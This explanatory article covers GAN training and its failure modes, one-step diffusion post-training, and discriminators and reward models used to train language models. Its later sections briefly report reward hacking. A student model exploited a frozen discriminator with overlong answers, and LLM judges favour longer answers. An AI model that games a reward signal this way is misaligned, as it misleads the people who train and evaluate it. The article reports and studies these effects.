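Once As make up more than 80% of the generator's output, they score below 0.5 and Bs score above it, so the generator starts to shift back toward Bs. A generator that makes only As is further from the data than one that makes As and Bs equally often. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that training the generator too long without updating the discriminator could cause this kind of failure, now known as mode collapse.

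### A stronger signal for a bad generator

The generator in the example starts out roughly right, but a new generator of faces produces something like static, which the discriminator soon rejects with near certainty. The generator then has almost nothing to learn from, because raising its score D from 0.01 to 0.02 only moves log(1 − D) from −0.010 to −0.020.

Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested a different loss for the generator, −log D(G(z)). The same small improvement lowers this loss from 4.61 to 3.91.

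The comparison is easiest to make with the logit, the number a that the discriminator's last layer produces before a fixed function turns it into a probability, D = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The slope of D with respect to a is D(1 − D), so by the chain rule

slope of log(1 − D) = −D(1 − D)/(1 − D) = −D,

slope of −log D = −D(1 − D)/D = −(1 − D).

Both slopes are negative, so training the generator on either loss pushes the logit up. When D gives a fake a score of 0.01, however, the gradient's size is 0.01 under the original loss and 0.99 under the alternative, 99 times as large. At 0.5 the two gradients are equal. At 0.99 the alternative gives the smaller gradient, but a fake that scores this high needs little correction.

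The alternative works better in practice, but the Jensen–Shannon result no longer describes what the generator minimises, because the two networks no longer raise and lower the same quantity. Goodfellow and colleagues say the equilibrium stays the same. Goodfellow says the only reason for the change is to give each network a strong gradient when it is losing.

Goodfellow once believed that the Jensen–Shannon divergence explained why GANs made sharper pictures than rival methods. By 2016 he had changed his mind, because GANs that minimised other divergences made sharp pictures too. He wrote that the real reason was not entirely clear.

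### What the proofs cover

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges to the data distribution if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and p_g itself moves in small enough steps. With D fixed, V is a linear function of p_g. Choosing the best D for each p_g instead gives a bowl-shaped curve with a single lowest point. In the table, V follows this curve, falling to −1.386 and rising again.

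The two-outcome example meets the conditions because training adjusts the generator's share of A directly and changes nothing else. In a real GAN, gradient descent changes the generator's weights, and a small change in one weight can alter the probability of a huge number of pictures at once. The loss is bowl-shaped as a function of the probabilities, but it can have many dips and flat stretches as a function of the weights.

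Before publication, a NIPS reviewer of *Generative Adversarial Nets* objected that the result "says nothing about realistic situations". Goodfellow and colleagues agreed that the proof did not cover the training of actual weights, but replied that it was meant to show that the criterion was sensible. The published paper states that "the proofs do not apply" in practice, and relies on the tendency of neural networks to perform well anyway. The proofs do establish what a GAN's objective rewards, which is not known for an arbitrary pair of competing networks.

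### The 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues trained GANs on three collections of small images: the MNIST handwritten digits, the Toronto Face Database and CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. Researchers usually score a generative model by the probability it gives to real images that it has not trained on. A GAN produces pictures without giving their probabilities, so the team needed a workaround. They placed a small bell curve around each generated picture, added the curves together to get a rough probability distribution, and measured how probable this made the real test images. Higher numbers are better:

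| Model | MNIST digits | Toronto faces |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 ± 2 | 1909 ± 66 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 ± 1.6 | 2110 ± 50 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 ± 1.1 | 1890 ± 29 |
| GAN | 225 ± 2 | 2057 ± 26 |

The GAN came first on digits and second on faces, where it trailed the leader by about as much as the margins of error. These scores are weak evidence because, as the team noted, the measure varies a lot and works poorly for data with many dimensions. For CIFAR-10, the team presented only sample pictures. They drew their samples at random and printed the most similar training image next to some of them to show that the generator had not memorised the data. They claimed only that the samples were at least competitive with those of the better existing models.

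One reviewer recommended acceptance but found the paper "quite preliminary", and another thought it might not yet be strong enough for the conference. In 2024 the same conference, by then renamed NeurIPS, gave the paper a Test of Time Award.

GANs were attractive in 2014 mainly because they were simple to run. Several rival models needed a long chain of random steps to produce each picture, and some also needed such chains during training. A GAN makes a picture in a single pass and trains with the same gradient calculation as any classifier. Goodfellow told Bauman that researchers using Boltzmann machines, the previous generation of generative models, spent a lot of time struggling to get recognisable digits at all.

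### Schmidhuber's claim to the idea

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who worked on competing networks in Munich in the early 1990s, maintains that GANs are a version of his own earlier work. Schmidhuber (2019) bases this mainly on "artificial curiosity", a method from 1990. One network produces outputs, such as actions, and a second network predicts their effects. The first learns to produce outputs whose effects the second predicts badly, so it maximises the prediction error that the second minimises. Schmidhuber says this method becomes a GAN when the effect of an output is 1 if the output belongs to a given set and 0 otherwise.

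Schmidhuber has also compared GANs to another of his methods, predictability minimisation (PM). In PM, one network encodes data as a list of numbers, a second tries to predict each number from the others, and the first learns to make them unpredictable. PM thus turns data into independent numbers, and a GAN does the reverse, starting from independent random numbers and producing data. One of the NIPS reviewers of the GAN paper, whom Goodfellow later identified as Schmidhuber, asked whether GANs should be called "inverse PM".

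Goodfellow and colleagues answered the second comparison in their published paper. They said that competition is the only thing that trains a GAN, while predictability minimisation adds it to some other task. The older method also compares single numbers, whereas a GAN passes a whole picture from one network to the other. Finally, they said that a GAN is a minimax game, while predictability minimisation is an ordinary optimisation problem. Schmidhuber disputed this in 2019, since his encoder maximises the same function that his predictor minimises.

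That description fits the definition of a minimax game, so Schmidhuber seems to be right on this point. The other two differences still hold, but they don't address artificial curiosity, which the 2014 paper does not mention. Schmidhuber also credits Olli Niemitalo, who published a blog post in 2010 about training a generator against a classifier to fill in missing parts of images, but never built the system. The general idea of training networks with opposite goals is therefore much older than 2014, and at least one person had already thought of using it to make realistic pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out what such a game converges to and showed that it could produce images.

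The argument has continued. The blogger akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, discusses a more recent essay in which Schmidhuber says that his adversarial game came 23 years before the GAN.

### Where the information comes from

The "given set" in Schmidhuber's description is the training data, and everything a GAN learns about the world comes from it. The generator never receives a real picture. Goodfellow notes that the generator's loss makes no direct reference to the training data, so all its information about real pictures comes through the discriminator. The discriminator learns from the real pictures and the generator's fakes, and any information about the world in the fakes also came from the training data.

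In the two-outcome example, suppose that 80% of the pictures in the world are As, but the training set has only 20 pictures, of which 15 are As. The discriminator compares the generator's output with the training set, so the game settles at 75% As. Collecting more real pictures would probably close the gap of five percentage points, but more training on the same pictures won't, because nothing in either network indicates that the sample was unrepresentative.

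GANs reproduce errors in their training data in the same way. MIT Technology Review describes a GAN that put random letters into its pictures of cats because the training images included cat memes with captions. The letters made the pictures look more like the training images, which were the discriminator's only standard of realism. The article adds that a GAN trained on dogs can make a dog with a new pattern of spots but can't come up with a new animal. Goodfellow says this is intentional, since the aim is a new sample from the same distribution. He says GANs have imagination but not creativity.

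The discriminator supplies the measure of error. Nobody has to specify what makes a face look real, and the measure changes as the generator's mistakes change. If the first fakes are too dark, for example, the discriminator can tell them from photographs by brightness alone. Once the generator gets the brightness right, the discriminator has to learn to use another feature, perhaps the shape of the ears. With the fixed list of statistics that Goodfellow's friends had in mind, the pictures would have stopped improving once they matched the list.

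People still choose the data, the form of the objective and the structure of both networks. As the generator gets closer to the distribution of its training data, the discriminator's scores approach 0.5 and the gradient that trains the generator shrinks to zero, so a GAN that trains perfectly ends up matching its data. AlphaZero did not have this limit because its training signal came from who won each game of Go, and the results can still distinguish a better player from a worse one when both are far stronger than any human.

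## Why adversarial training fails, and where it is used now

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a GAN reaches the right answer under ideal conditions, but real training often fails, usually in one of three ways. In cycling, the two networks keep adjusting to each other without settling. With vanishing gradients, the discriminator tells real from fake so easily that the generator gets almost nothing to learn from. In mode collapse, the generator makes only a few kinds of sample. Researchers needed about ten years to find a simple recipe that dealt with all three, and by then diffusion models had replaced GANs for most image generation. But GANs still run much faster than diffusion models, and engineers now use discriminators to speed diffusion models up.

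### Two networks going in circles

In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) reduced a GAN to two adjustable numbers, θ and ψ. Every real sample is 0, and the generator always outputs θ. The discriminator gives any input x the score ψx, a straight line with slope ψ, and a higher score means "more likely fake". They call this the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point.

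In the version with a linear loss, the generator lowers L and the discriminator raises it, where

L = ψθ.

The slope of L with respect to θ is ψ, and its slope with respect to ψ is θ. If both networks move at the same time with a learning rate of 0.1, each step is

new θ = θ − 0.1ψ, new ψ = ψ + 0.1θ.

The equilibrium is at θ = 0 and ψ = 0, where the generator's output matches the data and the discriminator gives everything the same score. Suppose training starts one unit away, with θ = 1 and ψ = 0. Squaring and adding the two new values gives

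(θ − 0.1ψ)² + (ψ + 0.1θ)² = 1.01(θ² + ψ²),

because the cross terms cancel. Every step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.01, and after 100 steps the distance is 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64.

| Step | Generator's output θ | Discriminator's slope ψ | Distance from equilibrium | Distance with a gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.63 |
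| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | 1.17 | 0.19 |
| 47 | −0.04 | −1.26 | 1.26 | 0.15 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| 100 | −1.41 | −0.85 | 1.64 | 0.008 |

At step 16 the generator's output is almost exactly right, but the discriminator's slope is close to its steepest, so it pushes the output past the target. The slope starts to fall only after the output has overshot, and by the time the slope reaches zero, the output is further from the target than where it started.

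Smaller steps slow the outward spiral without reversing it. With infinitely small steps, the two numbers would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. Mescheder and colleagues found that alternating the updates, as real GANs do, also leads to stable cycles, and that the original GAN loss has the same problem as the linear one.

Training settled in the earlier example with pictures A and B because the real and generated pictures overlapped and the discriminator was always at its best. Photographs are more like the Dirac-GAN. Almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static, so photographs fill only a thin slice of the space of possible pictures. The ordinary loss therefore doesn't make the discriminator level out in directions leading away from that slice, even when the generator is already perfect.

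A gradient penalty supplies the missing pressure by charging the discriminator for having a steep slope. In the Dirac-GAN the charge is (γ/2)ψ², where γ is the weight of the penalty, and the discriminator's step becomes

new ψ = ψ + 0.1(θ − γψ).

With γ = 1, the penalty reduces the slope by a tenth at each step, much as friction slows a pendulum. From the same starting point, the distance falls to about 0.008 after 100 steps. In a full-sized GAN, the penalty is γ/2 times the average squared length of the discriminator's gradient with respect to the picture. Researchers call it R1 when it is measured on real pictures and R2 when it is measured on generated ones. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to equilibrium, but a new GAN starts far from it.

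### When the discriminator wins too easily

The generator's original objective amounts to lowering the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose again that all the real data sit at 0 and the generator's output is at t. The divergence is 0.693 at both t = 3 and t = 0.01, and it drops to zero only at t = 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the divergence is flat wherever the two points differ, so its gradient can't move the generator's output toward the data. The alternative loss, −log D, strengthens a weak gradient, but there is no gradient to strengthen where the discriminator gives the same score to every picture near the generator's output.

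In 2017 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed the Wasserstein GAN, which replaces this divergence with the Wasserstein distance. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) describes this distance as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. In the example, the distance is the size of t, so it falls steadily from 3 to 0 as the generator gets closer.

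The discriminator becomes a "critic", which can give a picture any number as a score instead of a probability. The Wasserstein distance is the largest gap that any permitted critic f can open between its average scores:

W = max over f of E_data[f(x)] − E_g[f(x)].

The critic must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its scores for two pictures never differ by more than the distance between the pictures. Without this constraint, it could widen the gap between real and fake scores without limit by scaling up all its scores. For t = 3, the best critic is f(x) = −x, which scores the data 0 and the fake −3. Its slope is the same everywhere, so the generator gets an equally strong signal however far its output is from the data.

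Enforcing the constraint on a large network is hard. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight of the critic to a small range. A later version, WGAN-GP, uses a penalty that draws the critic's slope towards 1. Mescheder and colleagues found that neither version settles on the Dirac-GAN when the critic gets a fixed number of updates per generator update. The best critic's slope has to jump between −1 and 1 as the generator passes the target, and small gradient steps can't produce that jump. A slope of 1 is also the wrong aim once the generator reaches the target, because it keeps the generator moving. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP has still worked well in practice.

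### Mode collapse

The Wasserstein constraint doesn't rule out mode collapse either. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to ordinary discriminators scoring real and generated pictures separately. If a single boundary divides the real pictures from the fakes, the generator can do well by moving all its output just across that boundary, even if the pictures it makes are all alike.

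Huang and colleagues use a "relativistic" loss, introduced by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau in 2018, which depends on the difference between the scores of a fake picture and a real one paired with it. This in effect keeps a decision boundary near every real picture, so the generator can't minimize the loss by producing pictures from only one region of the data. Earlier work had proved that this loss has no local minima in which the generator leaves out part of the data. But Huang and colleagues show that gradient descent on it doesn't always converge, so they add both the R1 and R2 penalties.

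Huang and colleagues tested the combination on Stacked MNIST, where each image contains three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible digit combinations. A separate classifier counts how many of these a generator produces. With only the R1 penalty, training diverged under both the ordinary loss and the relativistic loss. Adding the second penalty made training stable, but the generator still produced only 693 digit combinations with the ordinary loss. It produced all 1,000 with the relativistic loss. Training could diverge with R1 alone despite the convergence proof because the proof applies only near equilibrium. The researchers think a powerful discriminator that is constrained only on real images can behave erratically on early fakes.

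Older GANs did worse on the same test. DCGAN, an influential 2015 design, covered 99 combinations, WGAN-GP covered 959, and StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, covered 940.

### The simplified GAN of 2025

Outside such tests, nobody can count the kinds of picture in a dataset, so researchers use a score called the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. They run real and generated pictures, typically 50,000 of the latter, through Inception, an image classifier, and record the features it computes for each picture. They then compare the averages μ and the covariances Σ of the two sets of features:

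FID = |μ_real − μ_gen|² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½).

A lower FID is better. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real pictures have a standard deviation of 2 on that feature, and a collapsed generator's pictures have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5, the FID is (2 − 0.5)² = 2.25. A lack of variety therefore raises the score, as do unrealistic pictures. Scores for different datasets are not comparable.

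Huang and colleagues used FID to find out how much of the complexity of modern GANs was necessary. StyleGAN2 scored 7.52 on a collection of face photographs in a short training run. Stripping out its special features and tricks raised this to 12.46, and the new loss lowered it only to 11.65. But training was now stable enough to replace the outdated network structure with a modern one, which brought the score down to 7.05. They named the result R3GAN. Fully trained, it compares well with both older GANs and diffusion models that run their network dozens or hundreds of times per picture:

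| Dataset | R3GAN, 1 run | Earlier GAN, 1 run | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 256 × 256 pixels | 2.75 | 3.78 (StyleGAN2) | 4.98 (200 runs) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.42 (StyleGAN2 with augmentation) | 2.48 (35 runs) |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 2.09 | 4.06 (BigGAN-deep) | 2.23 (79 runs) |

The table leaves out StyleGAN-XL, a GAN that scored an FID of 1.52 on the small ImageNet pictures. Its discriminator and the FID calculation each use a classifier trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Earlier research found that such a discriminator can improve FID without making pictures look better to people.

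R3GAN still covers slightly less of the variety in ImageNet than many diffusion models, with a recall of 0.59 against about 0.63. Huang and colleagues did not test it on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text, where diffusion models are strongest.

### Why diffusion models took over

A diffusion model is one network trained to remove noise. Engineers add random noise to a photograph, and the network learns to estimate the original, usually by minimising the squared error. No second network competes with it, so training avoids the instability that such competition can cause. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

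Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, say GANs fell out of favour because they were unstable and hard to scale up. They add that a GAN's objective requires the generator's pictures, taken together, to match the data, but doesn't specify which random input should produce which picture. Two inputs could swap pictures without changing the loss, so the generator keeps drifting among equally good solutions. When they trained a GAN with a standard transformer, the design that had helped diffusion models scale up, training diverged. To stabilise training, they added a loss that favours outputs close to their random inputs, which singles out one solution.

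Squared error blurred the video frames described earlier. A diffusion model avoids the blur by taking many steps. Its first estimate from pure noise is also a blurred average, but the model moves only a little way towards that estimate. It then estimates again from the slightly clearer picture, and each step rules out some possibilities.

This makes diffusion models slow. Many run their network between 25 and 500 times to make one picture, while a GAN runs its generator once. In early 2025, generating a few seconds of high-resolution video could take several minutes on one of the fastest chips. If engineers use squared error to train a diffusion model to finish in a single step, the blur comes back. Training with a discriminator can remove it, because a blurred picture is easy to tell from a photograph.

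### Making slow models fast

In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) started with a ByteDance diffusion model of 8 billion weights. They first trained a copy to imitate the model's output in one step, but the results were blurry. They then used this copy as the generator of a GAN and a second copy of the original model as the discriminator, and trained the two against each other on real pictures and videos.

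Without a gradient penalty, training collapsed quickly and the generator produced only plain colour. The software for training such large models couldn't compute the exact R1 penalty, so the team approximated it by adding a little noise to a real sample and penalising the discriminator if its score for that sample changed.

The finished model could make two seconds of 1280 × 720 video in one step, in real time on eight chips. Human raters compared its output with that of the original model running 25 steps. A positive score means that more raters preferred the one-step version:

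| Compared with 25 steps | Visual fidelity | Structural integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Images, one step | +37.2% | −13.1% |
| Videos, one step | +10.4% | −38.5% |
| Videos, two steps | +32.3% | −31.3% |

The discriminator improved texture and lighting beyond the original model's, probably because it trained on real footage instead of the model's own output. But bodies and objects more often came out wrong, especially in motion. Lin and colleagues suspect that a single pass doesn't have enough capacity to switch sharply between different kinds of picture.

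Much of the same team then extended the method to video that responds to a user's controls. In *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) report generating up to a minute of video at 24 frames a second and 736 × 416 resolution on a single chip. Long unbroken shots are rare in training data, where the average shot lasts eight seconds. The team therefore generated minute-long videos, cut them into ten-second segments, and trained the discriminator to compare these with real clips. This let them use ten-second real clips for training, whereas a squared-error loss would have required real minute-long videos as targets.

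*Stable Audio 3* (2026) also applies adversarial post-training to sound. It uses the method to turn an audio model into a one-step generator, and notes that the result doesn't depend on how good the original model was at the task.

For pictures, the most common comparison is FID on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. Progress since early 2025 has been fast, both with and without discriminators:

| Method | Date | Network runs | Discriminator | FID |
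|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT with REPA, a diffusion-type model | 2025 | 500 | No | 1.42 |
| MeanFlow | May 2025 | 1 | No | 3.43 |
| Adversarial flow model | November 2025 | 1 | Yes | 2.38 |
| CrossFlow | June 2026 | 1 | Yes | 1.62 |
| FiST | September 2026 | 1 | Yes | 1.47 |
| FiST | September 2026 | 3 | Yes | 1.11 |
| Training Dynamics Action | October 2026 | 1 | No | Below 1.1 |

*An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach* (Xu and Wang, 2026) introduces FiST. FiST first learned to imitate the 500-run model in the table's top row, reaching an FID of 5.23. Training against a discriminator then lowered its FID to 1.11, which is better than the imitated model's score, with three runs instead of 500.

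Using a discriminator is no longer the only good way to make image generation fast. In the last row, *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) trained its generator by regression towards fixed targets, without a discriminator or a slow model to imitate, and matched FiST in a single run.

FID is becoming a less reliable measure of image quality. Xu and Wang list one-step models trained directly to reduce the Fréchet distance, which reach an FID of 0.72, well below the 0.97 of the best many-step model in their comparison. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) therefore uses a different measure, which its training loss can't exploit and on which real photographs score 1. The best earlier generator scored about 2.05 and the paper's own model 1.30, so even the best models' images are still distinguishable from real photographs.

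### When two learners stop improving together

The largest question about AI improving AI was whether networks can supply useful training signals. FiST's discriminator did so without anyone rating pictures, and the improved model surpassed its teacher. But the benefit depended heavily on the discriminator, which judged pictures by features from a separate, frozen network. When Xu and Wang replaced that network with a version that had weaker features, and also used this version as the teacher, adversarial training brought no improvement and the FID stayed above 8.

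A stronger discriminator isn't always better either. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) turned two text-to-image models into one-step generators using only a GAN loss. On SDXL, a popular open model, their version scored an FID of 11.03, against 19.29 for the original, and matched the best score of an established rival method with about a ninth of the computing time. Their discriminator also relies on a frozen network, which they tried in three sizes. In that comparison, the smallest gave an FID of 15.14, the middle one 12.08 and the largest 16.33. They attribute this to the balance between the generator and discriminator, a problem they say their method reduces but doesn't resolve.

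Li and colleagues also recorded a way the two networks can fail together. The discriminator received the frozen network's features through a random mixing, which earlier designs choose once and keep. The pictures improved quickly at first, then slowly got worse. Throughout the decline, the discriminator still separated real pictures from fakes by a wide margin, about 5 units. But when they replaced the mixing with a new random one, the margin fell to roughly zero. The discriminator had learned distinctions that held only under the original mixing, and the generator had adapted to that mixing. Drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps lowered the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08.

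Neither network's training corrected this problem. Li and colleagues noticed it because they were also measuring FID, which compares the output with real photographs using a classifier that is not part of the adversarial training, and people then devised the fix. FID also misses some flaws. The one-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the other model they converted, had a much better FID than the original (13.73 against 18.01) but a slightly lower score from a network trained to predict which pictures people prefer.

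## Training a network with another network's judgements

The program training a GAN can label every picture as real or generated, but a program can't label an answer to a question as helpful or unhelpful in the same way. A language model in training may write millions of answers, far more than people could rate. The usual solution is to have people judge a small sample and train a second network, the reward model, to predict how they would judge the rest. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

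### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF starts with a language model that engineers have fine-tuned on good example answers. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a rater says which is better. People score single answers inconsistently, so *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recommends comparisons. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons.

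The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r, instead of the next word. Engineers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)).

This is the same function that turns a discriminator's logit into a probability. The loss for one comparison is

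L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.0 and answer B a score of 0.2. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a rater will choose A. If the rater does, the loss is 0.37. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.17, and the gradient with respect to the difference is about 2.2 times as large and has the opposite sign. If raters choose A three quarters of the time over many comparisons, the difference settles at log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. Adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions or the loss, because both depend only on the differences between scores.

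The reward model then takes over from the raters. Researchers call the language model in training the policy, π, and its starting version π_ref. Training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y is the policy's answer, and β sets the price of drifting away from the starting version. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the ones the reward model saw in its own training. It also protects the fluency of the text, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) notes.

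The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a vague answer 90% of the time and a clear one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2:

| β | Share of clear answers after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 23% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% |

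A low β is best if the reward model's scores are accurate, but if the model has scored the second answer too highly, a low β makes the policy give that mistaken answer almost every time instead of occasionally.

The computer can't run a gradient back through words as it does through pixels, so it samples answers and makes the good ones more probable. In GRPO, a widely used method, the network being trained writes a group of answers to one prompt. The computer subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 become −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, so the update makes the last answer more likely and the first two less likely.

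### AI feedback and model graders

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced some of the human comparisons used to train a reward model with comparisons made by a language model. The language model judged which of two answers was less harmful, using a short list of written principles, while people continued to judge helpfulness. One motive was speed, since developers could change the objective by rewriting a principle instead of collecting new labels.

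Model graders now often score answers directly. For each prompt, a person or a model writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the grader decides which ones the answer meets. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for naming the likely cause and 2 for clear language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria gets a reward of 7/10. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, call this method a standard way to train language models on tasks without checkable answers. Most of the team work at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

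Every answer must be graded at every training step, so the grader's price matters. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade during training and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that cost 20 times as much, for occasional checks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, measured how much accuracy a cheap grader loses by comparing graders with the majority vote of three frontier models from different companies. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, agreed on 92% of both.

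### Reward models and discriminators

Reward models and discriminators differ in what they learn from, and usually in whether they keep learning:

| | Reward model | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Pairs of answers, with a person's or model's choice between them | Reference answers and the generator's own output |
| Meaning of a high score | A rater would probably prefer this answer | This answer probably came from the reference set |
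| While the other network trains | Usually frozen | Keeps learning |
| Cost of a new label | A judgement by a person or model | Nothing, because the program knows the source |

The same pairwise loss can train either one. Researchers at Meta, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out what it produces when every pair contains one answer from a teacher model and one from a student model. For a given prompt, the best possible score is

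r*(y) = log[teacher's probability of y / student's probability of y] + a constant.

This score is the logarithm of the ratio that a GAN's discriminator estimates. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the student does the reverse. A then scores higher than B by log 4 − log(1/4) = log 16, or about 2.77. As the student becomes more like the teacher, the gap shrinks to zero. A frozen reward model keeps giving A the higher score even if the student always answers A.

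### The adversarial form returns

In November 2025 two teams brought this kind of competition back for current language models. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2025) used it to train small open models on the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. OpenAI sells access to that model's text but not its word probabilities, which ordinary distillation needs. The default approach, as *SODA* (2026) notes, is to fine-tune the student model to imitate the teacher's text word for word.

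Ye and colleagues call their method generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The discriminator is a copy of the student with a scoring layer. In a warm-up pass through 200,000 prompts, the student imitates the teacher while the discriminator learns to tell their answers apart. For two more passes, the student writes eight answers to each prompt, the discriminator's scores serve as rewards, and both networks keep learning. GPT-4o then graded the answers to 500 new prompts. A score of 50 meant an answer was as good as GPT-4o's own reference answer, and GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7.

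| Student | Before training | Imitation | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The 14-billion-weight student appears to beat its teacher, but its answers were a third longer (439 tokens, or word pieces, against 329), and language models used as judges tend to rate longer answers more highly. There is stronger evidence that GAD beats imitation. In almost all the comparisons judged by people, GAD won against the imitation-trained and untrained models more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

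Ye and colleagues also tried training the discriminator in advance and then freezing it, like an ordinary reward model. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning.

A discriminator trained only on the student's latest answers can lose its ability to detect earlier faults. For instance, if the student switches from inventing facts to refusing to answer, the discriminator is trained on few invented facts, and the student may start inventing them again. Ma and colleagues therefore filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from recent versions of the student. This raised average scores by 1 to 2 points over GAD. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy dropped below chance once instead of six times.

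The other method from November 2025 replaces the teacher model with expert answers. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) used a single language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons its way to an answer, and the critic compares it with an expert's answer and either picks which one is the expert's or declares a tie. The policy receives a reward when the critic picks the wrong answer and a smaller reward for a tie. Without ties, a critic facing two equally good answers would have to guess, which would add noise to training.

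They compared this method, called RARO, with several ways of learning from the same expert answers, and with training on a verifier's rewards where one existed. Poems had no verifier, so GPT-5 judged them against the expert's:

| Task | Untrained | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle (1.5 billion weights) | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
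| DeepMath, general mathematics (7 billion) | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's (7 billion) | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

Training with the critic produced 94% of the improvement that training with the verifier did on Countdown, but only 60% on DeepMath. Countdown answers are easy to check, since anyone can see whether four numbers combine to make 24, while checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem again. With a smaller model on DeepMath, RARO reached 41.3%, but only 35.4% when the critic trained without a store of old answers, which is about the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

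By October 2026 an adversarial judge could match a verifier on some tasks. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, trained a separate judge to estimate the probability that an answer came from the reference set, and used that probability as the only reward. The judge saw final answers and never the reasoning behind them. The team withheld the verifiers from this training and used them only to measure the results:

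| Task | Imitation | Verifier's reward | Adversarial judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| Countdown puzzles written as code | 44.9% | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Deriving chemical formulas | 94.5% | 67.9% | 81.6% |

A verifier gives every wrong answer a zero, so the generator learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers. The judge can score a near miss higher than a wild guess. But the two versions were not compared at equal compute, since the best judge on the code task had 32 billion weights and the adversarial version trained for longer than the verifier version. The adversarial version's lead on the first two tasks is within the margin of error, and on the third task plain imitation beat both.

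Larger judges helped a lot. On the code task, a judge with 1.7 billion weights reached only 71.8%. Ye and colleagues, however, had found that a bigger discriminator slightly lowered the student's scores. One possible reason for the difference is that Bou and colleagues paused the judge's training whenever its accuracy got too high, which kept it from getting too far ahead of the generator.

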